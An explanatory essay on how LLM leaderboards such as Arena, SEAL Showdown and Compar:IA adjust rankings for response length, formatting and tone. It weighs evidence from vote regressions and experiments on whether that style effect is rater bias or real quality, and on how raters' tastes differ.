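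Ranks make some changes look larger than they are. Five models shared sixth place before the adjustment because the votes could not clearly separate them, and when many models have similar scores, a small drop in score can lower a model's rank by many places. The post also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that "rise substantially", but with both adjustments it stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

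In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues at Arena, extended the method to tone. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to sort responses into five tones from very negative to very positive. They added the tones and the number of emoji to the regression, then refitted it without length and formatting.

| Feature | Weight with all features | Weight without length and formatting |
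|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold text | 0.014 | – |
| Emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |

Length still had the largest weight. Emoji had almost no weight of their own, but they may still have affected voters. A response full of emoji will usually count as cheerful, so the tone weights may include the effect of the emoji. The five tone columns are also collinear, because each response has exactly one tone. The votes can therefore show that users prefer a very positive tone to a neutral one, but not the effect of either tone by itself.

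The effect looks much larger in the post's simple win rates. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these rates don't control for length or for which models wrote the responses. If the strongest models of early 2025 were also the most cheerful, they would have won many of those votes anyway. Surprisingly, very negative responses also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. The researchers suggest that this reflects prompts such as "Roast me", which would be another case where using one weight for every prompt is wrong.

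After the adjustment for style and sentiment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while the more sober Claude 3.7 rose.

### SEAL Showdown and loading time

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard built into a chat application. Users talk to a model of their choice, and the application occasionally offers them a response from another model to compare with their chosen model's next response. The regression therefore has a term for whether a response came from the model the user was already talking to, as well as a constant for position. The style features are the differences between the two responses in token count, Markdown elements (the codes for headers, lists and bold text) and loading time.

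Users tended to prefer responses that were longer, had more formatting and took longer to load. A response 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These figures don't adjust for which models wrote the responses. Users are unlikely to enjoy waiting, but Scale AI suggests they may unconsciously take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. It acknowledges that factors missing from the statistical model could also explain the preference for slow responses. For example, longer responses take longer to load, and a model that spends more time on a question may answer it better.

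| Model | No style terms | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 1st | 4th |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2nd | 1st | 1st | 2nd | 1st |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2nd | 4th | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 2nd | 7th | 3rd | 3rd | 3rd |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5th | 3rd | 10th | 3rd | 8th |
| o3 | 9th | 11th | 10th | 5th | 9th |

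The two Gemini models wrote the longest responses and lost the most from the adjustment for length. The version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering fell to seventh after adjusting for loading time alone, but only to third after adjusting for all three features. OpenAI's o3 gained four places from the adjustment for formatting. Its API often returned text without Markdown, and Scale AI showed users that text unchanged. Some of o3's disadvantage may therefore have come from how the platform connected to the model.

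Scale AI uses the plain difference in tokens, so its length weight is in different units from Arena's. The table compares four formulas on the same pairs of responses, assuming a standard deviation of 200 tokens for AlpacaEval. DSArena applied its formula to word counts and other features. The formula adds 1 to each count and takes the difference in logarithms, which the table shows before scaling.

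| Lengths | Arena | SEAL Showdown | AlpacaEval | DSArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 | 0.33 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 520 and 500 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 and 300 | 0.25 | 200 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 2,500 and 1,500 | 0.25 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

Under Arena's measure, the last two pairs have the same length difference, while under SEAL Showdown's the last pair's difference is five times as large. SEAL Showdown's adjustment is therefore largest for models that write very long responses. The two leaderboards could correct the same votes differently, even though both are presented as controlling for length.

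### What Arena publishes now

Arena's text leaderboard now appears to show the style-controlled ranking by default. The changelog treats the plain model as an exception when it announces the switch for search. In *Text style control is out of sync*, a 2026 post on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, andreferretti pointed out that a model in the top ten on Arena's website was missing from the style-controlled data. Arena responded by updating that data, which makes sense only if the website was showing the style-controlled ranking. Arena's release of its leaderboard history includes versions with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents, but only one each for web development, images and video.

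Sentiment control doesn't seem to have become part of the default, although the researchers had planned to extend it to every category. When LMArena released 140,000 conversations in July 2025, its style-control data contained only Markdown and token counts, with no tone labels. LMArena has also published its ranking code, described in *Arena-Rank*, so outsiders can refit the model to the released votes with other features.

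The same regression can also adjust for influences other than style. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its one-model chats into comparisons. Votes from these chats favoured the response on the left, unlike the almost evenly split votes described earlier. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier responses. In May 2026, Arena added a term for each effect to the text, vision, search and document rankings.

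None of these leaderboard formulas contains a term for the rater. No such term is needed for severity when raters only pick a winner, but without one the formulas also treat careful and careless voters alike and give them the same style weights. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. This may exclude people who click at random, but it doesn't estimate anything about the remaining voters. The weight for length is an average over everyone whose votes count, including people who want long answers and people who dislike them.

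## Whether the style effect is bias or part of quality

Whether adjusting a ranking for style makes it fairer depends on why longer and more heavily formatted responses win. Leaderboards that subtract the effect of length treat that effect as a distortion. *MedArena* (2026), a study of clinicians' votes on medical answers, likewise tries to separate content from "spurious presentation variations", and counts length, headers, lists, bold text and citations as presentation. But a clinician has good reason to prefer an answer with citations, and the longer of two answers may be the only one that mentions a dangerous drug interaction.

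### Three explanations for one weight

In the earlier example, model A wrote 500 tokens and model B wrote 300. A had a raw lead of 0.4 logits, and the regression attributed 0.3 of it to length. At least three explanations fit these numbers.

Length by itself may sway raters, who see a long response, assume it is thorough and vote for it. If so, the content of A's responses is only 0.1 logits better than B's, and the adjustment rightly removes the rest of A's advantage.

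The extra tokens may instead carry content that users need, such as a step or a warning. In that case, A's content is 0.4 logits better, and length is a mediator, a step between a cause (A's thoroughness) and its effect (the votes). Adjusting for length would remove 0.3 logits of a real difference in quality.

Or A may reason more carefully, which makes its responses both longer and more often correct. Users vote for the correct answer regardless of length. Careful reasoning is then a confounder, a common cause of length and votes that makes length appear to affect votes. A's content is again 0.4 logits better, and the adjustment again removes 0.3 logits of real quality, because length is correlated with correctness.

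All three explanations predict that A wins 60% of the votes, and 52% when the regression compares responses of equal length. Researchers can tell the explanations apart by changing the responses, but not by collecting more votes of the same kind.

| Explanation | A's lead in content | Pad B's response to 500 tokens with filler | Cut A's response to 300 tokens but keep its conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
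| Length sways raters | 0.1 | B gains 0.3 | A loses 0.3 |
| Length carries needed content | 0.4 | No change | A loses 0.3 |
| Careful reasoning produces both | 0.4 | No change | No change |

In practice, the 0.3 logits could be a mixture of all three.

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports an example of the mediator problem in automated measurements. After the model was trained for a particular style, the rate at which it made certain disclosures fell by about 22 percentage points. The researchers concluded that controlling for length over-adjusted, because the training itself had changed the length. When they told the models how long to write, length alone reproduced most of the gap. They note that length could therefore have produced the gap, but that this doesn't establish that it did.

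Responses lose needed content when they get shorter. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) compared five models' answers with and without a cue that the user prefers brevity. With the cue, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median answer shrank from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical items its answers included fell from 88% to 70%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's median fell from 530 words to 152, and its share of critical items fell from 96% to 89%. So a user may be right to prefer the longer version, although several hundred extra words added only a few more critical items.

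Much of the rest may be of little use. For *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), two researchers annotated 500 responses from ten models and classed about 18% of the text as irrelevant. They classed another 21% as additional information and 11.5% as explanation, and thought the models could trim both when a concise answer is enough.

How long a response should be depends on the prompt. The guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) define verbosity relative to what the prompt asks for, so two responses with the same token count can get different verbosity scores.

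### The Compar:IA votes

In the largest recent attempt to separate these effects, Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner on the French arena Compar:IA. Because some users kept chatting after voting, the researchers reconstructed the text each user could see when voting. They then fitted a style-adjusted Bradley–Terry model to 116 language models, first with five formatting features, then adding length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary. Their main vocabulary measure is the share of different words within a moving window of 50 tokens, and it hardly depends on response length.

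The table gives the change in the odds of winning for an increase of one standard deviation in each feature.

| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
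| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

The last column leaves out about 10,000 votes that were missing a language measure. On the remaining 127,092 votes, the figure for bold text was +20.4% with only the formatting features included, so the fall to +11.0% (95% interval 8.8 to 13.6) comes from the added features, not the smaller sample. In an otherwise even contest, +20.4% means winning 54.6% of the time and +11.0% means winning 52.6%.

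As in the LMSYS fits, the estimated effect of formatting shrinks when the fit includes other features. The remaining 11% isn't necessarily bias either, because if models use bold text to mark the main points of a well-organised answer, users may be voting for the organisation.

Part of the raw pattern comes from differences between models. Without a term for each model, the figure for bold text in the full analysis was +29.1%. A language model's average use of bold text, headers and lists also had a correlation of 0.60 with its raw rating. Formatting could raise a model's rating, or better models could format more. The ratings come from the same votes, so they can't be used to tell which. The terms for each model remove lasting differences between models, but careful reasoning could still be a confounder within a single model, because a model may also organise its answer better when it reasons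 carefully about a question.

Some of the differences between tasks are easier to explain if formatting is useful. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on programming tasks and 6.1% lower odds on writing tasks. Bold text had a positive estimate in eight of nine types of task, the exception being translation, where there is usually little to emphasise. If raters just liked decoration, its effect should vary less between tasks. However, the researchers sorted the prompts by keyword without validating the method, a third of the prompts fitted no category, and the interval for bold text in translation includes zero.

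Among shorter responses, one standard deviation of extra length came with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with only 6.3% among longer ones. This difference is consistent with length adding useful content, since short responses are more likely to lack something that a few more sentences could supply. It is also consistent with raters being impressed by length itself, up to a point.

Zilinskas and colleagues then compared votes cast after one user message with votes cast after several. With only formatting features in the model, the figure for bold text fell from +30.1% after one message to +7.4% after several. With all the features, it fell from +15.8% to +3.1%. The figures for length and vocabulary also fell, from +10.9% to +7.7% and from +16.2% to +13.7% respectively, but neither change was statistically significant.

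The researchers suggest that bold text and headings act as cues to an answer's structure, and that these cues matter less once a user has seen how each model handles follow-up questions. They would also matter less if their appeal were superficial and faded as the conversation went on. Users also choose whether to continue, so the 11% who voted after several messages may have had different tasks or read more closely from the start.

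The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and Mistral Large fell 33, while GPT-5.3 rose 43. When the researchers adjusted for formatting alone, the change in a model's rating correlated at −0.98 with how heavily the model formats its responses. This correlation shows that the adjustment works as its designers intended, but it isn't evidence that the models it demotes had ranked too high.

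### Comparing the rankings with capability benchmarks

If users' liking for style is only a distortion, removing its effect might bring the ranking closer to outside measures of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this with rank correlations. The broadest measure they used was Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the index, which fell to 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and to 0.635 after full adjustment.

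The table shows how the correlation with each benchmark changed, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Benchmark | Matched models | Raw correlation | Change after formatting adjustment | Change after full adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | −0.014 (−0.079 to +0.054) | −0.081 (−0.199 to +0.005) |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | −0.011 (−0.063 to +0.035) | −0.088 (−0.223 to +0.011) |
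| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | −0.142 (−0.485 to +0.097) | −0.061 (−0.412 to +0.272) |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) | −0.165 (−0.527 to +0.035) |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | −0.014 (−0.149 to +0.073) | −0.077 (−0.364 to +0.022) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | −0.049 (−0.367 to +0.209) | −0.235 (−0.806 to +0.182) |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | −0.036 (−0.314 to +0.199) | +0.158 (−0.192 to +0.549) |

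Nearly all the changes are negative, but every interval includes zero. The seven rows also use the same votes and many of the same models, so they aren't independent evidence. The smallest samples provide very little information, because with ten models a correlation of 0.5 is compatible with true values from slightly below zero to almost 0.9.

The main comparison omits the models whose ranks changed most under style control. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control raised GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and lowered Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the style-controlled ranking more believable, but the researchers could not match either model to the Epoch index.

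A larger sample would narrow the intervals, but capability benchmarks would still be an imperfect measure of answer quality. GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath test whether a model can solve hard problems in science and mathematics. Compar:IA's users also ask for advice, summaries and help with writing, where a clear explanation is part of a good answer but does not raise a model's FrontierMath score.

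Even if adjusting for style clearly lowered the ranking's correlation with the benchmarks, that would not show that bold text is part of quality. Suppose users favour bold text for no good reason, and capable models happen to use more of it. The users' bias then pushes capable models up the raw ranking and improves its correlation with the benchmarks, so removing the bias would lower the correlation.

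Adjusting for formatting slightly raised the correlation with Arena's rankings, for example from 0.792 to 0.800 with its raw overall ranking, though the intervals for these changes also include zero. Arena's rankings also come from votes, so closer agreement could mean only that the two sets of users have similar tastes.

### Lawyers' choices with the lengths reversed

In an experiment, researchers can change the length of a response and ask people to choose again, which isn't possible with the Compar:IA data. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with practising lawyers in *JudgmentBench*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses to 30 tasks from a legal benchmark at three levels of quality, which they called excellent, good and intermediate. They set the level by prompting for more or less depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance.

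In 1,530 pairwise choices, the lawyers preferred the higher-level response 66.9% of the time. When they scored responses against a detailed rubric, the higher-level one came out ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Choices seemed to track quality better than scores, but the higher-level response was also the longer one in 99.3% of the choices. Lawyers who always picked the longer response would have picked the higher-level one almost every time, and no regression on these choices could have separated the effect of length from that of level.

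Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the same excellent response but a new intermediate one. The new intermediate response was longer than the excellent response by about as much as the old one had been shorter. If the excellent response had 2,000 words and the old intermediate one had 1,000, the new one would have about 3,000. Claude wrote it with the same instructions about quality, plus a target length.

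| Comparison | Choices | Excellent response won before | Excellent response won after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall drop was 26.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 11.3 to 41.1. To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer helps the excellent response exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changed. If *L* is the contribution of length and *Q* is the contribution of everything else, then

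before: 50% + *Q* + *L* = 70.3%

after: 50% + *Q* − *L* = 43.7%

Half the difference between the two lines gives *L*, about 13.3 points, which leaves 7.0 points for *Q*. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. If the two responses had been equally long, the excellent one would have won about 57% of the time. These estimates are imprecise, since the 95% interval for the share associated with length runs from 43.5% to 94.2%.

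Yang and colleagues do not call this share bias, for two reasons. Legal work often gets longer because it covers more exceptions and finer distinctions, so the longer response may contain more useful analysis. Writing a new response to a target length may also change the quality in other ways.

The second point is serious. Excellent responses were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones, so the new intermediate response had to be about three times as long as the old one. A model that has to write that much more will probably raise more legal issues. If the lawyers ignored length and only counted the sound points in each response, the original excellent response would often have won because it made more of them, and the new intermediate response could have overtaken it for the same reason. Content alone could therefore produce the win rates in the table, including the whole 66%.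 The extra text may instead have been poor and put the lawyers off, in which case 66% understates the effect of length.

In the original choices, the higher-level response won 64.0% of the time when the length gap was under about 340 words and 65.7% when it was over about 960, which counts against a simple effect of length. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have responded more to which response was longer than to how much longer it was. Leaderboard formulas that treat the effect of length as linear would describe such raters poorly.

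### Rewriting a response without changing its content

A better experiment would change a response's style but not its content, and Zilinskas and colleagues call for arenas to run one. An arena could take a model's response and produce a second version that makes the same claims without bold text or headings. People who don't know the purpose of the study would list the claims in each version, and the researchers would discard any pair whose lists differ. The arena would then show each user one of the two versions at random, next to a response from another model. Because of the random assignment, the formatting can't be a sign of careful reasoning or of a prompt that calls for structure. If the formatted version wins more often, the formatting must have caused the difference.

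The number of votes such an experiment needs depends on how much bold text changes the win rate. Suppose the plain version wins 50% of the time. If bold text raises this to 54.6%, the arena needs about 3,700 votes, split evenly between the two versions, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If bold text raises it only to 52.6%, the arena needs about 11,500 votes, which is less than a tenth of the number Zilinskas and colleagues analysed.

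The independent check of the content is essential because rewriting can change meaning in ways that are easy to miss. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies how language models change the certainty of scientific findings when paraphrasing them. Its researchers showed people the original and the paraphrase in random order and asked which was more confident. An arena could use the same check, since crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues found fewer errors in assertive answers. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), a study of how judge models rate research ideas, two annotators compared 320 rewrites with their originals and assessed whether the scientific substance had survived, whether the quality seemed the same, and whether the differences were mainly stylistic.

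The closest human test of formatting in model responses, from Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), used only 30 pairs of responses. The two responses in each pair had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other had headers, bullets and bold text. Two people, one of them Soumik, chose the formatted version 57% of the time, with a margin of error of about 13 points, and agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. Four of five judge models chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs, which is good evidence that those models favor formatting more than these two people did. For human raters, the result is compatible with anything from a mild dislike of formatting to a preference much stronger than the one in the Compar:IA votes.

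The evidence on length is stronger, though the best experiment did not use model responses. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) took ten reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and padded them from an average of 268 words to 755. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the multiple-choice answers in full. They then randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to see either an original or a padded version. The padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 on average and the originals 3.73. A randomly chosen score for a padded review was higher than one for the original 64% of the time, counting ties as half (95% interval 60 to 69).

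This is the padding test from the table of three explanations, and the result suggests that length alone sways raters. Scores for separate criteria rose too, which looks like a halo effect. Part of the rise in coverage scores may be fair, since a copied abstract does make a summary more complete. But raters also thought the padded reviews' judgments were better supported, even though repetition adds no support. Each rater saw only one version, so the experiment doesn't show whether the padding would have won votes in a side-by-side comparison, where the repetition might have been more obvious.

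Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found a similar effect with explanations by language models. They asked people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct, and varied the length of the accompanying explanation. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the extra text had contained useful evidence, people should have improved at this. With long explanations, they gave a correct answer a higher estimate than an incorrect one 54% of the time, compared with 57% with no explanation and the 50% expected from guessing. The models, which included GPT-3.5, are old, and the participants rated one answer at a time instead of choosing between two.

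Neither experiment rules out that longer responses also contain more content. Soumik ran a padding test and a cutting test on five judge models. When responses were padded, three of the models favoured the longer version by 24 to 44 percentage points, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. When Soumik cut good responses to about 40% of their length, all five preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. Some judge models therefore prefer longer responses whether or not the extra text is useful. Running both tests on human raters would show how much of the length weight comes from useful content and how much from padding.

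Other style changes have had little effect on people's judgments. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), people trusted posts that an AI had expanded and reformatted about as much as the originals, though they weren't choosing between answers to a question. Automatic measures suggested that the content had stayed much the same. In *Mind the Style* (2026), people who used a friendly chatbot rated its helpfulness at 6.16 on average, and those who used a blunter one rated it at 5.98, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the effect of padding may not hold for every feature that a leaderboard might adjust for.

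The effect of presentation may also depend on whether the content is right. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* describes an experiment that presented the same health texts as a chat with a language model, an online article or a forum discussion. Readers found the chat and the article about equally credible overall, but they believed false texts more when these appeared as a chat. The format also indicates where a text comes from, so layout alone doesn't account for this effect. If formatting helps wrong answers more than right ones, a single style weight will correct too little for style in wrong answers and too much in right ones.

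Even a perfect rewriting experiment would not settle whether the style effect is bias, because formatting can be useful without adding content. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people learn from teaching materials. A user who prefers the bold version because it makes the warning easier to find has not made a mistake. To distinguish usefulness from mere attraction, an arena could ask users a question about the response after they vote. If the bold version helps them answer correctly, at least part of their preference for it is justified. If it only makes them more confident, as long explanations did in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the case for removing its effect is much stronger.

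The leaderboard's formula could also use a weight measured by experiment. Suppose length has a weight of 1.2 in ordinary votes, but only 0.5 in an experiment that pads randomly chosen responses. In the example of A and B, the leaderboard would then remove 0.125 logits from A's lead instead of 0.3. A would stay ahead by 0.275 logits, a win rate of about 57%, and would keep the credit for any useful content that came with the extra length. The experiment would need several kinds of padding, because filler that annoys readers lowers the quality of the response and makes the effect of length look weaker than it is.

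## Raters who want different styles

Some users prefer bullet points and others prefer prose, but the leaderboard formulas apply the same style weights to everyone. Unlike severity, these differences in taste still affect the result when a rater compares two responses.

### Why taste survives a comparison

Let *w* be the average weight for a style feature and *t* one rater's taste, so that this rater's own weight is *w* + *t*. If *s*(A) and *s*(B) are the amounts of the feature in the two responses, the rater's impressions before noise are

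*a* + (*w* + *t*) × *s*(A) − *ρ*

*b* + (*w* + *t*) × *s*(B) − *ρ*

Subtracting the second from the first gives

log-odds that this rater chooses A = *a* − *b* + (*w* + *t*) × *z*

where *z* is the style difference, *s*(A) − *s*(B). Severity cancels, as before. Taste multiplies the style difference, so it cancels only if both responses have the same amount of the feature. Differences in consistency survive too, but a positive consistency factor only strengthens or weakens a rater's preference, whereas taste can reverse it.

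Suppose 60% of raters have a weight of +1 for bullet points and the other 40% have a weight of −0.5. The average weight is 0.4, so the two groups' tastes, measured relative to that average, are +0.6 and −0.9. Now suppose two responses have equally good content, but the bulleted one scores 1 higher on the style measure. The first group chooses the bulleted response 73% of the time and the second group 38% of the time. Overall, raters choose it 59% of the time, so a regression with a single weight would estimate that weight at about 0.36.

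No rater has a weight close to 0.36. A leaderboard that subtracts 0.36 logits removes only about a third of the advantage that bullets have with the first group. It also increases their disadvantage with the second group, where a fair correction would add half a logit.

The pooled weight also depends on how different the responses are.

| Style difference | First group chooses bullets | Second group chooses bullets | All raters choose bullets | Pooled weight per unit |
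|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 38% | 59% | 0.36 |
| 2 | 88% | 27% | 64% | 0.28 |
| 4 | 98% | 12% | 64% | 0.14 |

As the difference grows, each group becomes more certain of its choice, and the overall rate approaches the first group's share of the raters. An analyst who saw only the pooled votes might conclude that all raters like a few bullets but don't want more.

### Tastes among Arena's voters

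Fradkin and colleagues estimated how much users' tastes differ on Arena. Their thirteen style features were length, ordered lists, unordered lists, headers, bold text, tables, emoji, links, reading ease, positive tone, negative tone, assertive wording and tentative wording. For each feature, they assumed that users' weights follow a normal distribution and estimated its mean and standard deviation. A judge model, GLM 5.2, scored the factual accuracy of every response from 0 to 10. They fitted the model to 115,396 votes and kept another 12,921 to test it.

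Judged accuracy had the largest effect on votes, mostly at the low end of the scale. For a user with average tastes, a response scored 7 for accuracy beats an otherwise identical response scored 3 in 73% of votes with a winner. A response scored 10 beats one scored 7 only 57% of the time. A response one standard deviation longer than the other wins 60% of the time, so for this user, that much extra length roughly offsets a drop in accuracy from 10 to 6.

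The table shows the features users differed on most. The weights for length and bold text are per standard deviation, and the others are for having the feature at all. The last column follows from the assumed normal distribution.

| Feature | Average weight | Standard deviation across users | Users with a negative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9% |
| Bold text | 0.06 | 0.26 | 41% |
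| Table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 42% |
| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 46% |
| Link | −0.06 | 1.5 | 52% |
| Assertive wording | −0.05 | 0.41 | 55% |

Most users like longer responses, though to different degrees. Users are fairly evenly split on the other features listed in the table. The average user prefers a response with a table 54% of the time, yet 42% of users would rather have the same response without one. A near-zero weight for emoji, like the one in Arena's sentiment analysis, could therefore result from strong likes and dislikes canceling out. Users' preferences vary most for links, but links affect few votes because only 4% of responses contain one.

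To see whether these tastes matter for choosing a model, the researchers simulated 1,000 users and ten language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best for the average user. When users differed only in their style tastes, another model was best for 27% of them. This rose to 53% when users could also differ in how much they liked reasoning models and other model attributes. These results come from the fitted formula, with no new human votes, so they depend on how accurately it estimates taste.

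### Inferring tastes from unlinked votes

Fradkin and colleagues estimate how tastes vary without following individual voters, treating every vote as if it came from a different person. Much of their evidence comes from how users' choices change with the options they have, including the option to reject both responses.

Suppose a table raises a response's utility by 1 logit for half of all users and lowers it by 1 logit for the other half. The responses are otherwise equal, and rejecting both has the same utility as a response without a table.

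| Responses shown | First response wins | Second response wins | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has a table | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Only the first has a table | 37% | 32% | 32% |
| Both have a table | 32% | 32% | 37% |

When only one response has a table, the users who like tables give it a slight lead. When both have one, the users who dislike tables can avoid them only by rejecting both responses, so rejections rise. If every user had the same weight for tables, that weight would have to be +0.14 to fit the second row and −0.14 to fit the third. A mix of users who like and dislike tables fits both rows.

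This inference depends on the model's other assumptions. A table might add less appeal when the other response has one too, which could produce a similar pattern even if raters all had the same taste. The inference also requires raters' tastes to be unrelated to the prompts and to the features of the responses, but users write their own prompts, and those who like tables may ask for comparisons that call for them.

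The researchers checked the method by generating 100 artificial sets of votes from their fitted model and refitting the model to each. On average, they recovered the larger standard deviations to within 5%, but their estimates of the smallest ones were unreliable. This check shows that the method works if people vote as the model assumes, but it doesn't test that assumption.

Even with the right model, the spread might not reflect lasting differences between people. In the example, half of the users always like tables and half always dislike them, but the percentages would be the same if every user liked tables half the time and disliked them the other half. Arena links only some votes to the same person, mostly within one sitting. Fradkin and colleagues do not use those links, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell the two cases apart.

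Some of the changes may come from the task. The researchers summarise each prompt with three scores, and increasing one of them by a standard deviation raises the win rate of the longer response from 60% to 66%. Three scores can't capture everything a user might want from a particular answer, and whatever they miss can be counted in the estimated spread of tastes.

Errors by the judge model can also look like differences between users. If the judge gives a correct answer a 3 for accuracy and a false one a 10, a careful user who picks the correct answer will seem indifferent to accuracy. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored a sample of the responses, it agreed with GLM, the original judge, on whether accuracy was low, middling or high for 81% of them. But it agreed on only 46% of the responses that GLM had scored as middling.

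The finding that 16% of users put no weight on judged accuracy is therefore shaky, and it also depends on the researchers' decision to rule out negative weights. When they allowed negative weights, the model fitted about equally well and implied that 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers. A version with three types of user fitted better than either and put 35% of users at a weight near zero. The data support the claim that users differ in how closely their votes follow the accuracy scores, but the share who don't care about accuracy is much less certain.

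### Following the same people

Separating lasting tastes from passing ones requires several judgments from each person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged the same pairs twice and preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. People with an 80% chance of choosing a particular response each time would also repeat their choice 68% of the time. The repeated judgments don't show whether people reversed a choice because their taste changed or because they were careless.

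Chen and colleagues' study of stated priorities had a median of six conversations per person. Participants also wrote comments after each conversation, and the researchers searched these for requests for shorter or longer answers. They then checked whether the requests matched how much the same person's ratings rose with answer length in other conversations.

People's requests matched their length weights. Someone who had asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would have a length weight about 6.2 points lower than someone who had made no such requests, enough to cancel the average weight of 5.6 points per standard deviation. Few people asked that consistently, so this is an extrapolation. The link was weaker, at 3.5 points, but still clear when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. Their search rules probably found only about a fifth of all requests,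 so these results cover people who were explicit about what they wanted.

By contrast, people's relative priorities among seven broad attributes, such as factuality and creativity, did not predict their length weights. A developer who wants to know whether a user likes short answers would do better to ask about length directly.

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in style weights was stable by allowing each weight to vary both between people and between one person's conversations. For length, the stable differences between people had a standard deviation of 0.17, compared with an average weight of 0.23 in the same unit. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people have a lasting preference for shorter responses. The share in the Arena study was the same, but the exact match is partly luck because the Arena figure may include temporary changes.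 A cruder method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to rule out that people have no lasting differences in how much they like length.

For most of the twelve features in the study, weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. The Arena estimates may therefore include a good deal of variation between conversations by the same person.

A few conversations reveal little about one person's tastes, even if those tastes are lasting. When the researchers split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights separately, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. The tastes may still be real. In simulations with stable differences of the estimated size, the correlation for length was still only 0.04, because six conversations are too few.

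Personal information also did little to improve prediction. A model with the same weights for everyone correctly ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs. The most helpful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the average person raised it by 1.11. Fradkin and colleagues are more optimistic. In their simulations, 40 choices are enough to get 58% of the benefit of knowing a user's tastes, though the simulated users never change their minds.

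### Preferences about citations

Raters might also differ in their taste for citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions from SciArena, where researchers judge the responses. Like Fradkin and colleagues, they used a model with an average weight for each feature and departures from that average. However, the weights vary by subject, question type and pair of language models, so the study doesn't estimate individual raters' tastes.

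The SciArena votes could not have revealed those tastes anyway, because the data include only the majority preference for each pair. In the example with bullet points, a majority of three randomly chosen raters would favour the bulleted response 63% of the time, which implies a weight of 0.54. Taking the majority therefore makes the pooled preference look stronger than it was.

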